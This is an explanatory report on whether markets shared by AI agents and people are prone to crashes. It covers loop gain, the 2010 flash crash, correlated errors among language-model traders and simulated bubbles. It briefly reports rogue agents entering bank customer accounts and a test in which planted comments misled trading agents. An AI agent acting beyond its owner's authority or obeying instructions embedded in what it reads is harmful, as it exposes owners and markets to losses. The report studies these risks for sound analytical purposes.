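# Stability of markets shared by AI agents and people

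## AI agents in human markets: basic terms and present use

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as placing an order or making a payment, without a person approving each one. Companies are building agents that shop, pay, trade and move money in the same markets as people, shops and banks. Central bankers and AI researchers have begun to ask whether these shared markets will be more prone to crashes, bank runs and crises than earlier markets were.

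A woman might ask her AI agent to book a week by the sea in August and let it pay from her bank account. Its first choice of room is also the first choice of another traveller's agent, and both must deal with a third agent, which sells rooms for the hotel. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a nearly identical case, in which the two personal agents bid against each other until one gives way, and the winner pays the loser for the concession. The loser can then spend that money on another request that matters more to its user.

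If the hotel charges in euros and the woman's money is in pounds, her payment also leads, after a few steps, to a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Her few hundred pounds don't change the exchange rate, because the currency market has high liquidity, meaning that traders can buy or sell large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Rooms in one seaside hotel in August have almost no liquidity, so two agents competing for one of the last few can push up the price, and a man who books on the hotel's website that evening without an agent pays more as a result. Such links, through which events in one part of the economy change events in another, are called coupling.

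Systemic risk is the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working, not just one firm. It arises when the links that let an agent book a hotel room carry much larger sums, for example when millions of agents move their owners' savings on the same morning. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of British finance, discussed this risk in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent does what its owner intended.

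### How separate the two economies are

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. They classify agent economies by origin and permeability. An agent economy is intentional if somebody built it for a purpose, and emergent if it arose because many people adopted agents for their own reasons. Permeability is how much events in either the agent economy or the human economy can affect the other. They expect the sandbox economy to be highly permeable, although the word "sandbox" suggests isolation.

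A simulated exchange where researchers watch agents trade play money is intentional and close to impermeable. A marketplace that a government sets up for agents to buy real computing time under special rules would be intentional and permeable. Agents that use the ordinary shops, banks and exchanges form an emergent and fully permeable economy, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that the "sandbox" is then just the existing economy with AI agents in it. An emergent but impermeable economy is the hardest combination to picture, but they allow that some separation might arise by itself, for instance if people and AI systems have practical trouble transacting with each other.

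Permeability is a matter of degree, but an agent economy must be somewhat permeable to be useful. For example, an agent cannot book a holiday if it cannot pay a hotel. Designers can limit the points of contact with the human economy, and Tomašev and colleagues consider a separate currency for agents as one way to do this.

Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and permeable agent economy unless somebody changes course. One reason is that agents are spreading through many industries at once, and common standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside data and software, plug them into systems that people already use. The more important reason is that no single actor controls permeability, even though it results from human choices. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call it a collective property.

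A bank that lets customers' agents in, for example, wins the customers who like the convenience, while most of any added risk to the financial system falls on everyone else. A bank that keeps agents out loses that business and lowers the permeability of the whole economy only by its own small share. Tomašev and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1973 essay on such choices began with ice hockey players. Many players wanted a rule requiring everyone to wear a helmet but played without one as long as there was no rule. The paper describes permeability as "the critical and controllable design variable" and, in the next sentence, as outside any single actor's control. Both descriptions can be true, but only if the actors find a way to bind each other to common rules.

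About a year after the paper appeared, the large American banks began to restrict or block agents supplied by other companies, which fits the paper only in part. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, names JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley as having done so after reports of rogue agents entering customer accounts. The banks complained that they could not tell an agent acting on a customer's orders from one that was not.

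Financial firms restrict outside AI agents in different ways. According to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese news agency's round-up, Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts, while the head of Bank of America wants a human to take part in authorising outgoing transfers. The broker Charles Schwab, which holds $13.3 trillion of client assets, blocks agents that log in with a client's password but plans to offer controlled access that would let an outside AI model read balances and investment research but not transfer money. Schwab is also promoting its own AI assistant.

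So the default turned out less permeable than Tomašev and colleagues feared, even without any collective agreement. That counts against their prediction but hardly against their reasoning, because each firm set its limits alone and for its own protection. No US federal law fully settles who pays when an agent causes a loss. A bank that solved that problem for itself, perhaps with digital credentials that prove what a customer has authorised, would have good commercial reasons to open up to agents again, and its rivals would then be under pressure to do the same.

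### Loop gain

Whether an open border between the two economies is dangerous depends on what happens after a first disturbance. Suppose bad news knocks 1% off the price of a share. Some holders react to the fall itself and sell, which pushes the price down by a further 0.6%. Others react to that second fall in the same proportion, for another 0.36%, and the next round takes off about 0.22%. The constant ratio between one round and the round before it, 0.6, is the loop gain: the size of the further change that a change causes when its effects feed back, as a fraction of the first change. For a first shock s and a gain g, the rounds add up to

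s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s / (1 − g)

With g = 0.6 the 1% fall ends up as 2.5%, and with g = 0.9 as 10%. At g = 1 every round is as large as the one before and the sum has no limit, and above 1 the rounds grow. A market is stable in this sense when its gain is below 1, and the lower the gain, the less the market magnifies a shock. The gain can also be negative. If a fall attracts bargain hunters whose purchases undo half of it, g is −0.5 and the 1% fall shrinks to 0.67% after some smaller moves up and down.

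The same increase in gain has a larger effect when the gain is already high. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 turns a 2% fall into one of 2.5%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 turns a 5% fall into one of 10%. The same newcomers can therefore be harmless in one market and ruinous in another where people already reacted strongly to price changes. The final fall is also very hard to predict when the gain is close to 1. An economist who knew only that the gain lay between 0.85 and 0.95 would have to forecast a fall of between 6.7% and 20%.

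Permeability affects the gain, g. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's reactions produce a gain of 0.4, and agents' reactions add another 0.5 if all of them reach the market. With a barrier that lets through a fifth of the agents' selling, the gain is 0.5 and a 1% shock becomes a 2% fall. Without the barrier, the gain is 0.9 and the same shock becomes a 10% fall. If the agents instead buy when prices fall, and so contribute −0.2, giving them full access reduces the final fall from 1.67%, which people would produce by themselves, to 1.25%. Whether agents destabilise the market depends on which way they trade after a fall and how many of them trade the same way.

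The formula leaves out how long a round lasts. Nine tenths of the total fall happens within five rounds at a gain of 0.6 and within twenty-two at 0.9, but a round might take a day or a few thousandths of a second, and that determines whether anyone can step in before the fall ends. The formula also treats the gain as fixed, when real gains change with the size of the fall. An investor who bought shares with borrowed money may hold them through a drop of 1% but have to sell after a drop of 5%, so a market can be stable against small shocks and unstable against large ones. The gain can also shrink as the price falls, because at some price the sellers run out or buyers with cash turn up, which is why no actual price falls without limit. A single g cannot describe an economy with thousands of markets or show who bears the losses. Agents might also change how often first shocks occur, by making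 more or fewer mistakes than people, without changing the gain.

This formula can easily express the central worry of Tomašev and colleagues, although they do not use it themselves. They fear that if the border between the agent economy and the human economy is open, a collapse among fast-moving agents, like the 2010 flash crash in American shares, would spread directly to the human economy.

### What agents do in finance now

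The best figures on the present use of AI agents come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. It is the fourth in a series of surveys that the Bank conducts with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms behave. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the wording of the survey's categories, which matters more than usual here. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents, and the percentages below refer to those 105.

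| How the firm uses agents | Share of firms | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|
| To support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| To carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| With conditional autonomy: a human must approve certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| With broad autonomy: agents start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to well over 100% because a firm can use agents in several ways. The 80% reported in headlines is for systems that only advise a human, which are not AI agents in the sense of something that acts without approval at each step. The 46% is a closer measure of agent use. Even the firms in that 46% mostly use agents for office work, most commonly for general productivity and writing code. Some 16% use agents to communicate with customers automatically, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than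 9%, or about nine firms, use agents or plan to use them in the coming year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

These are shares of firms, not of money, so two firms with broadly autonomous agents could be very small or very large. The firms described themselves, and all of them are under British regulation, so an agent that a private investor runs through a foreign broker would not appear. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a comprehensive assessment. Still, other evidence is consistent with the results. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee judged in November that the use of agents in systemically important functions remains limited, and it asked for safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial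 Times report, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

Computers have traded shares at high speed for years, but they mostly run conventional algorithms, which execute a strategy that people fixed beforehand. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) excludes such programs from its survey of the field for that reason. It describes an agentic trading system as one that would watch the market continuously, change its strategy when conditions change, coordinate with other agents and keep its own risk within bounds, while humans set only the overall goals. The trade publication A-Team Insight describes how a trading firm can combine the two. Fast, predictable programs do the buying, selling and market making, while agentic AI warns people when a model's assumptions stop holding,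 and people decide how to respond. Most of what researchers know about machines and market stability comes from the simpler programs, so it can be applied to AI agents only with some care.

Agents have got about as far in shopping as in trading. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents to recommend things, with humans still making the purchase. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, added that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were all working to automate that last step, so that she could tell an agent to "book my holiday" and do nothing more. The bank restrictions of October hinder this, since an agent that cannot reach its owner's account has to stop at the checkout. Many owners may be content with that. Ingham (2026), in *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks*, reports polling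 by the research company Attest in which few people would let an AI assistant move their savings or trade investments, though they were willing to hand over smaller chores.

Traders doubt that agents will take over soon. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, gives two of their reasons: an agent could go rogue, and relationships between people matter a lot in markets where a large deal starts with a phone call. Traders have an interest in giving this answer, and some of their bosses are less sceptical. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, senior managers name hedging and bond markets as well suited to automation, and one wonders whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an engineer and a risk manager to supervise them.

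Traders and banks both give reasons that concern trust. None of them claims that the models cannot do the work, so the present low numbers could rise as fast as firms change their minds. Breeden noted that trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to low-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this "could change quickly". By her figures, the length of software task that the best models can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024. At that pace, it would grow eightfold over the year covered by the surveyed firms' plans.

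Firms that hand trading to agents may also take it back when markets become volatile. Eden Simmer, who heads equity trading at the fund manager Pimco, told a conference that in a large volatility event "the first thing you do is you shut the machine off" and turn to a human, according to The TRADE's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say*. This is sensible caution for one firm, but if many firms rely on agents as buyers and market makers and all shut them off at the same time, the liquidity those agents supplied disappears just when sellers need it most.

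## Machine speed and human delay

A market can run out of buyers even when no firm switches off its machines. On a modern exchange, the first buyer is often a fast program that resells within seconds or minutes. Its owner earns a little on each purchase and resale, and limits how much the program may hold at once. Investors who could keep the shares for years, such as pension funds, mostly decide at human speed. The fast programs can hold shares until these slower buyers arrive, but they can't buy more once they reach their limits.

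During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, fast traders in American share-index futures were willing to hold about 6,000 contracts between them, and sellers offered about 42 more contracts each second than long-term buyers took. At that rate, the fast traders would have reached their limit in about two minutes and twenty seconds. If slower buyers needed longer than that, the price had to fall far enough to attract somebody sooner. According to *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, automation had by then given American share trading "little human interaction or real-time oversight".

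### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The US regulators of futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash, and their staffs released a joint report on 30 September 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists it with related documents. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later studied a single market in more detail in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using confidential records of trades by more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before.

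That market was the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth a little over $50,000, and it traded only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. Nobody there had a formal duty to keep buying when prices fell.

Traders had been nervous all day because of worsening economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner. Buyers were already becoming scarce at 2:32 p.m. New York time, when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

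On the three previous days, about 5,900 contracts had changed hands in an average minute. At that pace, the program would have sold some 530 a minute and needed well over two hours to finish. It sold about 35,000 in the first thirteen minutes, about five times that rate, because volume had shot up. The 9% rule makes sense if heavy trading means many willing buyers, but much of the trading that afternoon consisted of fast programs passing the same contracts around.

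At first there were enough buyers, including fast traders, other middlemen and some long-term investors. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought futures and sold the corresponding shares, which moved the selling pressure into the stock market. Futures and a large fund that tracks the same index both fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

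Then the fast traders began selling mostly to one another. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. At 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The fund company's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

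At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

The pause covered only the futures, and buyers went on disappearing from many individual shares after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Many of the sellers were small investors who had left stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if a price falls below a set level. A stop-loss order lets a slow person react at machine speed, but in its simplest form it sets no lowest acceptable price. Share indices fell by 9% and lost more than a trillion dollars of value within half an hour, by the count in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock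 Market Off a Cliff?*

### Why the buyers ran out

Most of the fast traders did not leave the market. Kirilenko and colleagues identified the sixteen busiest accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. These accounts took part in 34% of volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself. The way their holdings moved with the price did not change significantly while the price was falling. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, on that day or any other, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Most of the excess went to traders who could hold more, probably because they were offsetting the contracts by selling shares.

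So ordinary behaviour was enough to cause most of the shortage. A supervisor looking for programs that had begun to act strangely would have found little among the fastest ones. Some traders did make matters worse. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply at the same time. The slower market makers changed their trading pattern during the crash, and the joint report found fewer of them active. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but that their response had made it worse. This is compatible with the later finding that their behaviour did not change, because a habit that is harmless on a quiet day can do damage when somebody is selling 75,000 contracts.

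The joint report treats the fund company's sale as the trigger. CME Group rejected the conclusion that trading in its futures caused the crash. Its reply, reprinted in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), describes the sale as genuine hedging by a manager with a $75 billion portfolio. CME Group had an obvious interest in the matter, but large investors do hedge, and a market that crashes when one of them hedges is itself fragile. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's program had only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it a less aggressive seller. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its orders were offers of this kind and half were for immediate execution.

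Their own explanation is that the links between markets broke. Normally, arbitrageurs buy where a large seller is selling and quickly resell elsewhere, so the seller in effect reaches buyers in every market (Menkveld, 2017). If they stop, the seller has only local buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers what it calls suggestive evidence that this happened. INSEAD Knowledge reports the main part of that evidence, which is that prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and the shares where this happened first were the first to crash. This sequence doesn't establish the cause, since arbitrageurs may have withdrawn because prices had become too volatile to trade on. But if the explanation is right, the links that carried the fall from futures into shares had also been protecting the futures market, and losing them would have made the first fall steeper.

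The US government later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader accused of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. His orders are highly unlikely to have caused the crash, because the nervous market and the huge sale fit the data without them. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". The regulators' staffs had taken a similar view within three weeks of the crash. FIA (2010) reported that they were examining delayed market data and poor coordination between exchanges, as well as the selling and the loss of market makers. These accounts disagree mostly about what started the fall, but all are consistent with the view that too few buyers could act within a few minutes.

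### What five seconds changed

The exchange's circuit breaker stops trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would otherwise move the E-mini by more than six index points, which was then a little over half a percent of its price. During the pause, traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction that sets one opening price from all the waiting orders.

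CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders supply the liquidity that led to the rally. The timing fits, and so does the mechanism, because the pause stopped the hot-potato trading and let buy orders collect before sellers could take them. Still, this is a single case, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause. Five seconds is too short for a fund manager to notice a fall, find out the reason and decide to buy, so the first new orders presumably came from programs or from people who were already watching. Official advisers thought that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might not be enough in future, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

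In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite an international finding that failures of AI agents carry special risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. The 2010 trading pause created such an opportunity, but it was useful mainly to other machines.

### Shopping agents that all switch at once

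Buyers who react late can also overcorrect. Suppose fast traders' reactions give a market a loop gain of 0.6, and bargain hunters lower it by 0.2. If everyone reacts at once, a 1% shock ends as a fall of 1.67%. If the bargain hunters react one step late, to the last price they saw, the fall first reaches 2.5%, then shrinks to 1.25%, and eventually settles at 1.67%. If the fast traders' gain is 0.9 and the bargain hunters lower it by 0.5, the total is still 0.4, but each overshoot is five times as large as the one before, so the delay makes the market unstable even though the same correction would calm it if it came immediately.

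Ordinary goods can swing in the same way. Imagine two courier firms that raise their prices when their vans fill up and cut them when the vans are half empty. Customers' AI agents compare the two prices once an hour, and some of them move to the cheaper firm. Its vans fill up, its price rises, and an hour later the other firm is cheaper. If d(t) is the price gap in hour t, then

d(t+1) = −g d(t)

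The minus sign means that the firm that was more expensive is now the cheaper one. As an invented example, suppose that for every 1% of the more expensive firm's customers who switch, a price gap of 0.24 pence opens in the other direction. If a gap of 10 pence makes 5% of them switch, the next gap is 1.2 pence, so g is 0.12. If it makes 50% switch, the next gap is 12 pence, so g is 1.2.

| Hour | 5% switch (g = 0.12) | 50% switch (g = 1.2) | As before with g = 1.2, but only half the agents check each hour |
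|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −1.2 | −12 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 14.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −17.3 | −0.01 |

The swings die out if fewer than about 42% of customers switch in response to a 10-pence gap, and grow if more do. They eventually stop growing because a firm cannot lose more customers than it has. In the middle case, the gap reaches 24 pence after five hours and stays there, with every customer changing firms every hour. Someone without an agent who compares prices at breakfast and books at lunchtime may well pick the more expensive firm.

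The model assumes that the two services are identical, that all agents check at the same minute, and that each expects the price it sees to last, even though thousands of others are reacting to it. It also assumes that switching rises in proportion to the price gap and that prices follow demand automatically. This last assumption fails for many goods. For example, a bookshop with a full warehouse has no reason to charge more after each order, so the model suits hotel rooms or computing time better than books.

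Fixed contracts reduce the gain, g. If 60% of customers have agreed a price for the year, g falls from 1.2 to 0.48 and the swings die out. If a capacity limit instead prevents the cheaper firm from taking more than 30% of its rival's customers, the price gap never settles, but it cannot exceed 7.2 pence after the first hour.

Staggered timing is the most effective of these remedies in the model. When half the agents check each hour and the rest stay where they are, the new gap is −1, the average of the old gap of 10 and the −12 that a full switch would produce. The swings would then die out at any g below 3. Adding a random delay to each agent would be enough to stagger the checks, but every owner would want their own agent to check first, while the cheap vans still have room.

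### Learning agents and market makers in simulation

The courier customers' agents never learn from the last hour's mistake, but *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) examines what happens when agents do learn. In its market, a formula quotes a price to anyone and changes it after every trade, as on many cryptocurrency exchanges. In the simplest version, each period's price change is random news plus a push from traders who react to the direction of the last change. The push is in the same direction as that change if trend-followers dominate, and in the opposite direction if traders who bet against the trend do.

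Two such markets, with pushes of equal size in opposite directions, have the same volatility, trading volume and share of bad periods. But when the push is as large as the typical news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the trend-following market and 1.2 in the other. A regulator who watches only volatility therefore cannot tell a market that prolongs its falls from one that reverses them. A test that uses the order of the price changes can identify the type of market with at most a 5% chance of error. It needs 27 observations when the push is as large as the typical news, and about 2,700 when the push is a tenth as large.

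Aldridge then adds agents that learn which strategy is most profitable. They can trade with the trend, trade against it or stay out, and they pay a fee on each completed trade. Trading against the trend always loses money in this model, because the trend-followers keep pushing the price against those trades. Trading with the trend becomes more profitable as more agents do it. In a worked example, if 15% of the learners start by trading with the trend, almost all of them end up staying out. If 40% start that way, 98% end up trading with the trend, and the average run of falling prices lengthens from 2.62 periods to 3.59.

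Market makers can afford to trade against the trend because they earn the spread between their two prices. In the same example without any learners, they shorten the average run from 2.62 periods to 2.00. But when learners' capital grows to 1.7 times the trend-followers' trading, the market makers all leave at once, and the average run jumps from 3.00 to 3.37 periods. They leave together because each departure makes trends last longer, which increases the losses of the market makers who remain. They return only after the learners' capital has fallen by more than half.

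This result resembles the popular picture of the 2010 flash crash more than the records, which show fast traders reaching their usual limits. It comes from formulas, which Aldridge checked by simulation. In the model, the learners choose among three fixed rules and everyone acts once per period, so there are no slow humans. The result does not show that agents in real markets behave this way.

In a companion study, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), Aldridge and many co-authors used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train agents on real hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. Each agent traded separately, and its trades did not move the price. Agents rewarded for following trends had frequent but short spells of losses, while those rewarded for steady returns had the most stable risk-adjusted returns.

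Such tests can make trend-followers look safer than they are. A trend-follower sells out within two periods of a fall, so its own losses are brief, but in a shared market its sales prolong the fall for everyone else. The price data show no sign that trend-followers dominated these markets from one hour to the next. Runs of hours in which prices fell more than 2% lasted 1.09 to 1.13 hours on average, compared with 1.02 to 1.04 if hours were independent. Aldridge attributes the difference to turbulent hours tending to cluster.

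### Liquidity on ordinary days

The case for automated trading rests on how markets work on ordinary days. MFA, the American hedge fund association, told the SEC that changes in the share market, including new technology, had brought more liquidity, narrower spreads and lower trading costs. Its members profit from these markets, but E-mini trading records give its claim some support. In the three days before the crash, about half of the fast traders' volume came from orders that supplied liquidity by waiting for someone else to trade against them.

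In *High-Frequency Trading and Market Quality* (2022), the CFTC economists Coughlan and Orlov ran a broader test, using ten years of records from nine futures markets. They found a strong association between fast traders' participation and market quality, measured by spreads and by how far trades move prices. These markets have no rival exchanges, so the records covered all trading. However, the association does not show which came first, since fast firms may prefer markets that already work well.

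Even a clear benefit on average would be weak evidence about crashes. The fall of 6 May 2010 lasted about thirteen minutes, roughly 1/75,000 of the trading hours in ten years, so it could hardly affect a ten-year average. Trading can be cheaper on almost every day even if buyers suddenly disappear on one of them. MIT Sloan Management Review similarly describes fast traders as benign much of the time but capable of creating fierce volatility in a nervous market.

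AI agents could help fill the gap. In their survey of agentic AI in finance, Aldridge and colleagues see considerable potential for better liquidity, but also new risks to stability. An agent built on a language model may take seconds or minutes to decide, which is far too slow to compete with the trading programs of 2010 but much faster than a pension fund's committee. At that day's pace of selling, the fast traders could have held out for a little over two minutes, so agents that started buying after one minute would have been in time. But in Aldridge's model, profit-seeking agents buy in a falling market only if somebody pays them to.

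## Many agents making the same decision

AI agents can react quickly enough to buy or sell in the second minute of a crash. A thousand of them could steady a price or sink it, depending on whether they buy or sell and how often they make the same decision. Most AI agents run on language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text. A few companies make the leading models and train them on overlapping data. Investment firms give the models similar instructions, and the agents read the same prices and headlines.

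Some of the similarity between models shows up in ordinary tests. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models that found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. When agents in a market share such mistakes, the effects add up.

### How a small correlation adds up

Suppose that N agents each place an order in the next minute, counted as positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. Each agent's orders average zero over time and have variance v. The correlation between any two agents' orders is r, which is 0 if their orders are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the total order consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of rv each:

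Nv + N(N − 1)rv = Nv[1 + (N − 1)r]

The square root of this is the typical size of the total order. In an invented example, 1,000 agents each have a typical order of 100 futures contracts.

| Correlation r | Typical total order (contracts) | Compared with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10,500 | 3.3 times |
| 0.1 | 31,800 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 70,700 | 22 times |
| 1 | 100,000 | 32 times |

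The fast traders of 6 May 2010 had a combined limit of about 6,000 contracts. They could have absorbed a typical total order from these agents if the correlation between any two agents' orders were 0, but not if it were 0.01. A correlation of 0.01 is very hard to detect in any one pair of agents, because one agent's orders then account for only a ten-thousandth of the variance in the other's.

Testing one agent at a time cannot reveal the problem, because with N = 1 the formula gives v, whatever r is. A regulator who tests a thousand agents separately measures only v. Even a trial with ten agents could easily miss the problem, since a correlation of 0.1 makes their typical total order only 38% larger than it would be with no correlation. Measuring r requires comparing what many agents do in the same situation.

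Correlated orders make the first shock to a price larger, and the market's loop gain then magnifies that shock. If the agents also react alike to falling prices, the loop gain itself increases.

The formula doesn't account for whether the agents are right. If a thousand of them buy a share because they have all correctly judged it too cheap, the price reaches the right level sooner. For this reason Ross and colleagues split each order into a corrective part, which pushes the price towards the true value, and a remainder. If the remainders are correlated, adding agents doesn't make them cancel out. The variance of their average is v(1 − r)/N + rv, where v and r now refer to the remainders, and only the first term shrinks as N grows.

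### Correlation between different models

To measure r, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's orders that the price gap explained, then compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that did better on general tests of ability had more closely matched remainders. Coming from the same company had no significant effect. The variance of the average remainder could not fall below 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5.

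That number is very high, but part of it may come from the method. All the models saw the same trends and analysts' views, and a sensible reaction to either counts as remainder. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if they shared just as many mistakes. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent.

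Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Agents running on a single model traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. With each of three models, the price stayed closer to the true value when the agents made up a larger share of the market. Agreement helped in this case because the agents' shared view was correct.

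In another version, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate of true value was 25–30% too high. When only agents traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only the random programs traded. The orders of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were a harmless mixture. This test was extreme, since real news is rarely unanimous. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily the models obey instructions in what they read.

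### Bubbles among language-model traders

Agents can also make mistakes together without false news. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) adapted a classic experiment in which human traders tend to produce a bubble, where the price rises far above true value and then falls. Twenty agents running on the same model each started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for twenty periods. Each period, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, averaging 0.7. The experimenters bought back all shares for 14 each at the end. A share was therefore worth 14 throughout (0.7 / 0.05 = 14), and the prompt included this value. The agents could neither borrow nor sell shares they didn't own.

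The average price across fourteen models nevertheless rose above 14 in the early periods and later came back down. The models differed widely. For six of them, the table gives the typical pricing error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between the price and 14. In the mixed markets, two models supplied twelve agents each.

| Model | Error in a market of its own | Error in mixed markets |
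|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |

Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 are the same size and come from the same company, but one produced the worst bubbles of all and the other produced almost none. An update to a popular model could therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents on the same day, for better or worse.

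The agents expected recent price changes to continue. After a 10% rise in the latest period, their forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were about four to six percentage points higher. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Because fewer traders hesitate, a shared forecasting error is more dangerous. Ouyang and Sui had another language model score the agents' written notes for twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the notes contained much more about buying an overvalued share to resell it later, but hardly more about copying other traders. The agents had reached the same decision from the same price chart, with little sign of imitation.

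Ouyang and Sui found that they could change the bubbles by adding an instruction to every agent's prompt that encouraged or discouraged a particular habit. Their text describes the results as scores, but the numbers make sense only as average prices. The average was 16.96 with the ordinary prompt, 22.28 when the agents were encouraged to chase trends, and 15.44 when they were discouraged from doing so. Stories of a new era that justified higher prices had an even larger effect, but telling agents to follow or not to follow the crowd had no significant effect.

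Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require calming instructions in the prompts of commercial trading agents. The experiment gives the idea some support, but it also shows how much damage a bad shared instruction could do. Putting the same sentence into every prompt would make the agents more alike, and nobody has tested what happens when that sentence is wrong for the circumstances.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports more reassuring results from an earlier experiment of the same type. Most models settled on prices near the true value, both in markets of their own and in mixed ones. GPT-3.5 pushed prices up without a clear crash, and Mistral and Grok 2 produced modest rises, but these were weaker than the bubbles people usually produce. Most models also forecast prices more accurately than people did.

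The choice of models could explain much of the disagreement. Six of the fourteen models in Ouyang and Sui's study kept the price within about 0.6 of the true value on average, so a researcher who had tested only those six would have concluded that language models don't create bubbles. Much stronger models have since replaced nearly all of the models in both studies, and the new ones may not behave like either group. Neither experiment had human traders in the same market as the agents.

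### Do language models herd less than people?

Broadly, herding means that many traders take the same side of the market at the same time. Economists often use the term more narrowly, to mean that a trader ignores private information to follow the majority. Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested for this narrower kind of herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026). They note that the International Monetary Fund had listed herding among the most-cited risks of generative AI in capital markets.

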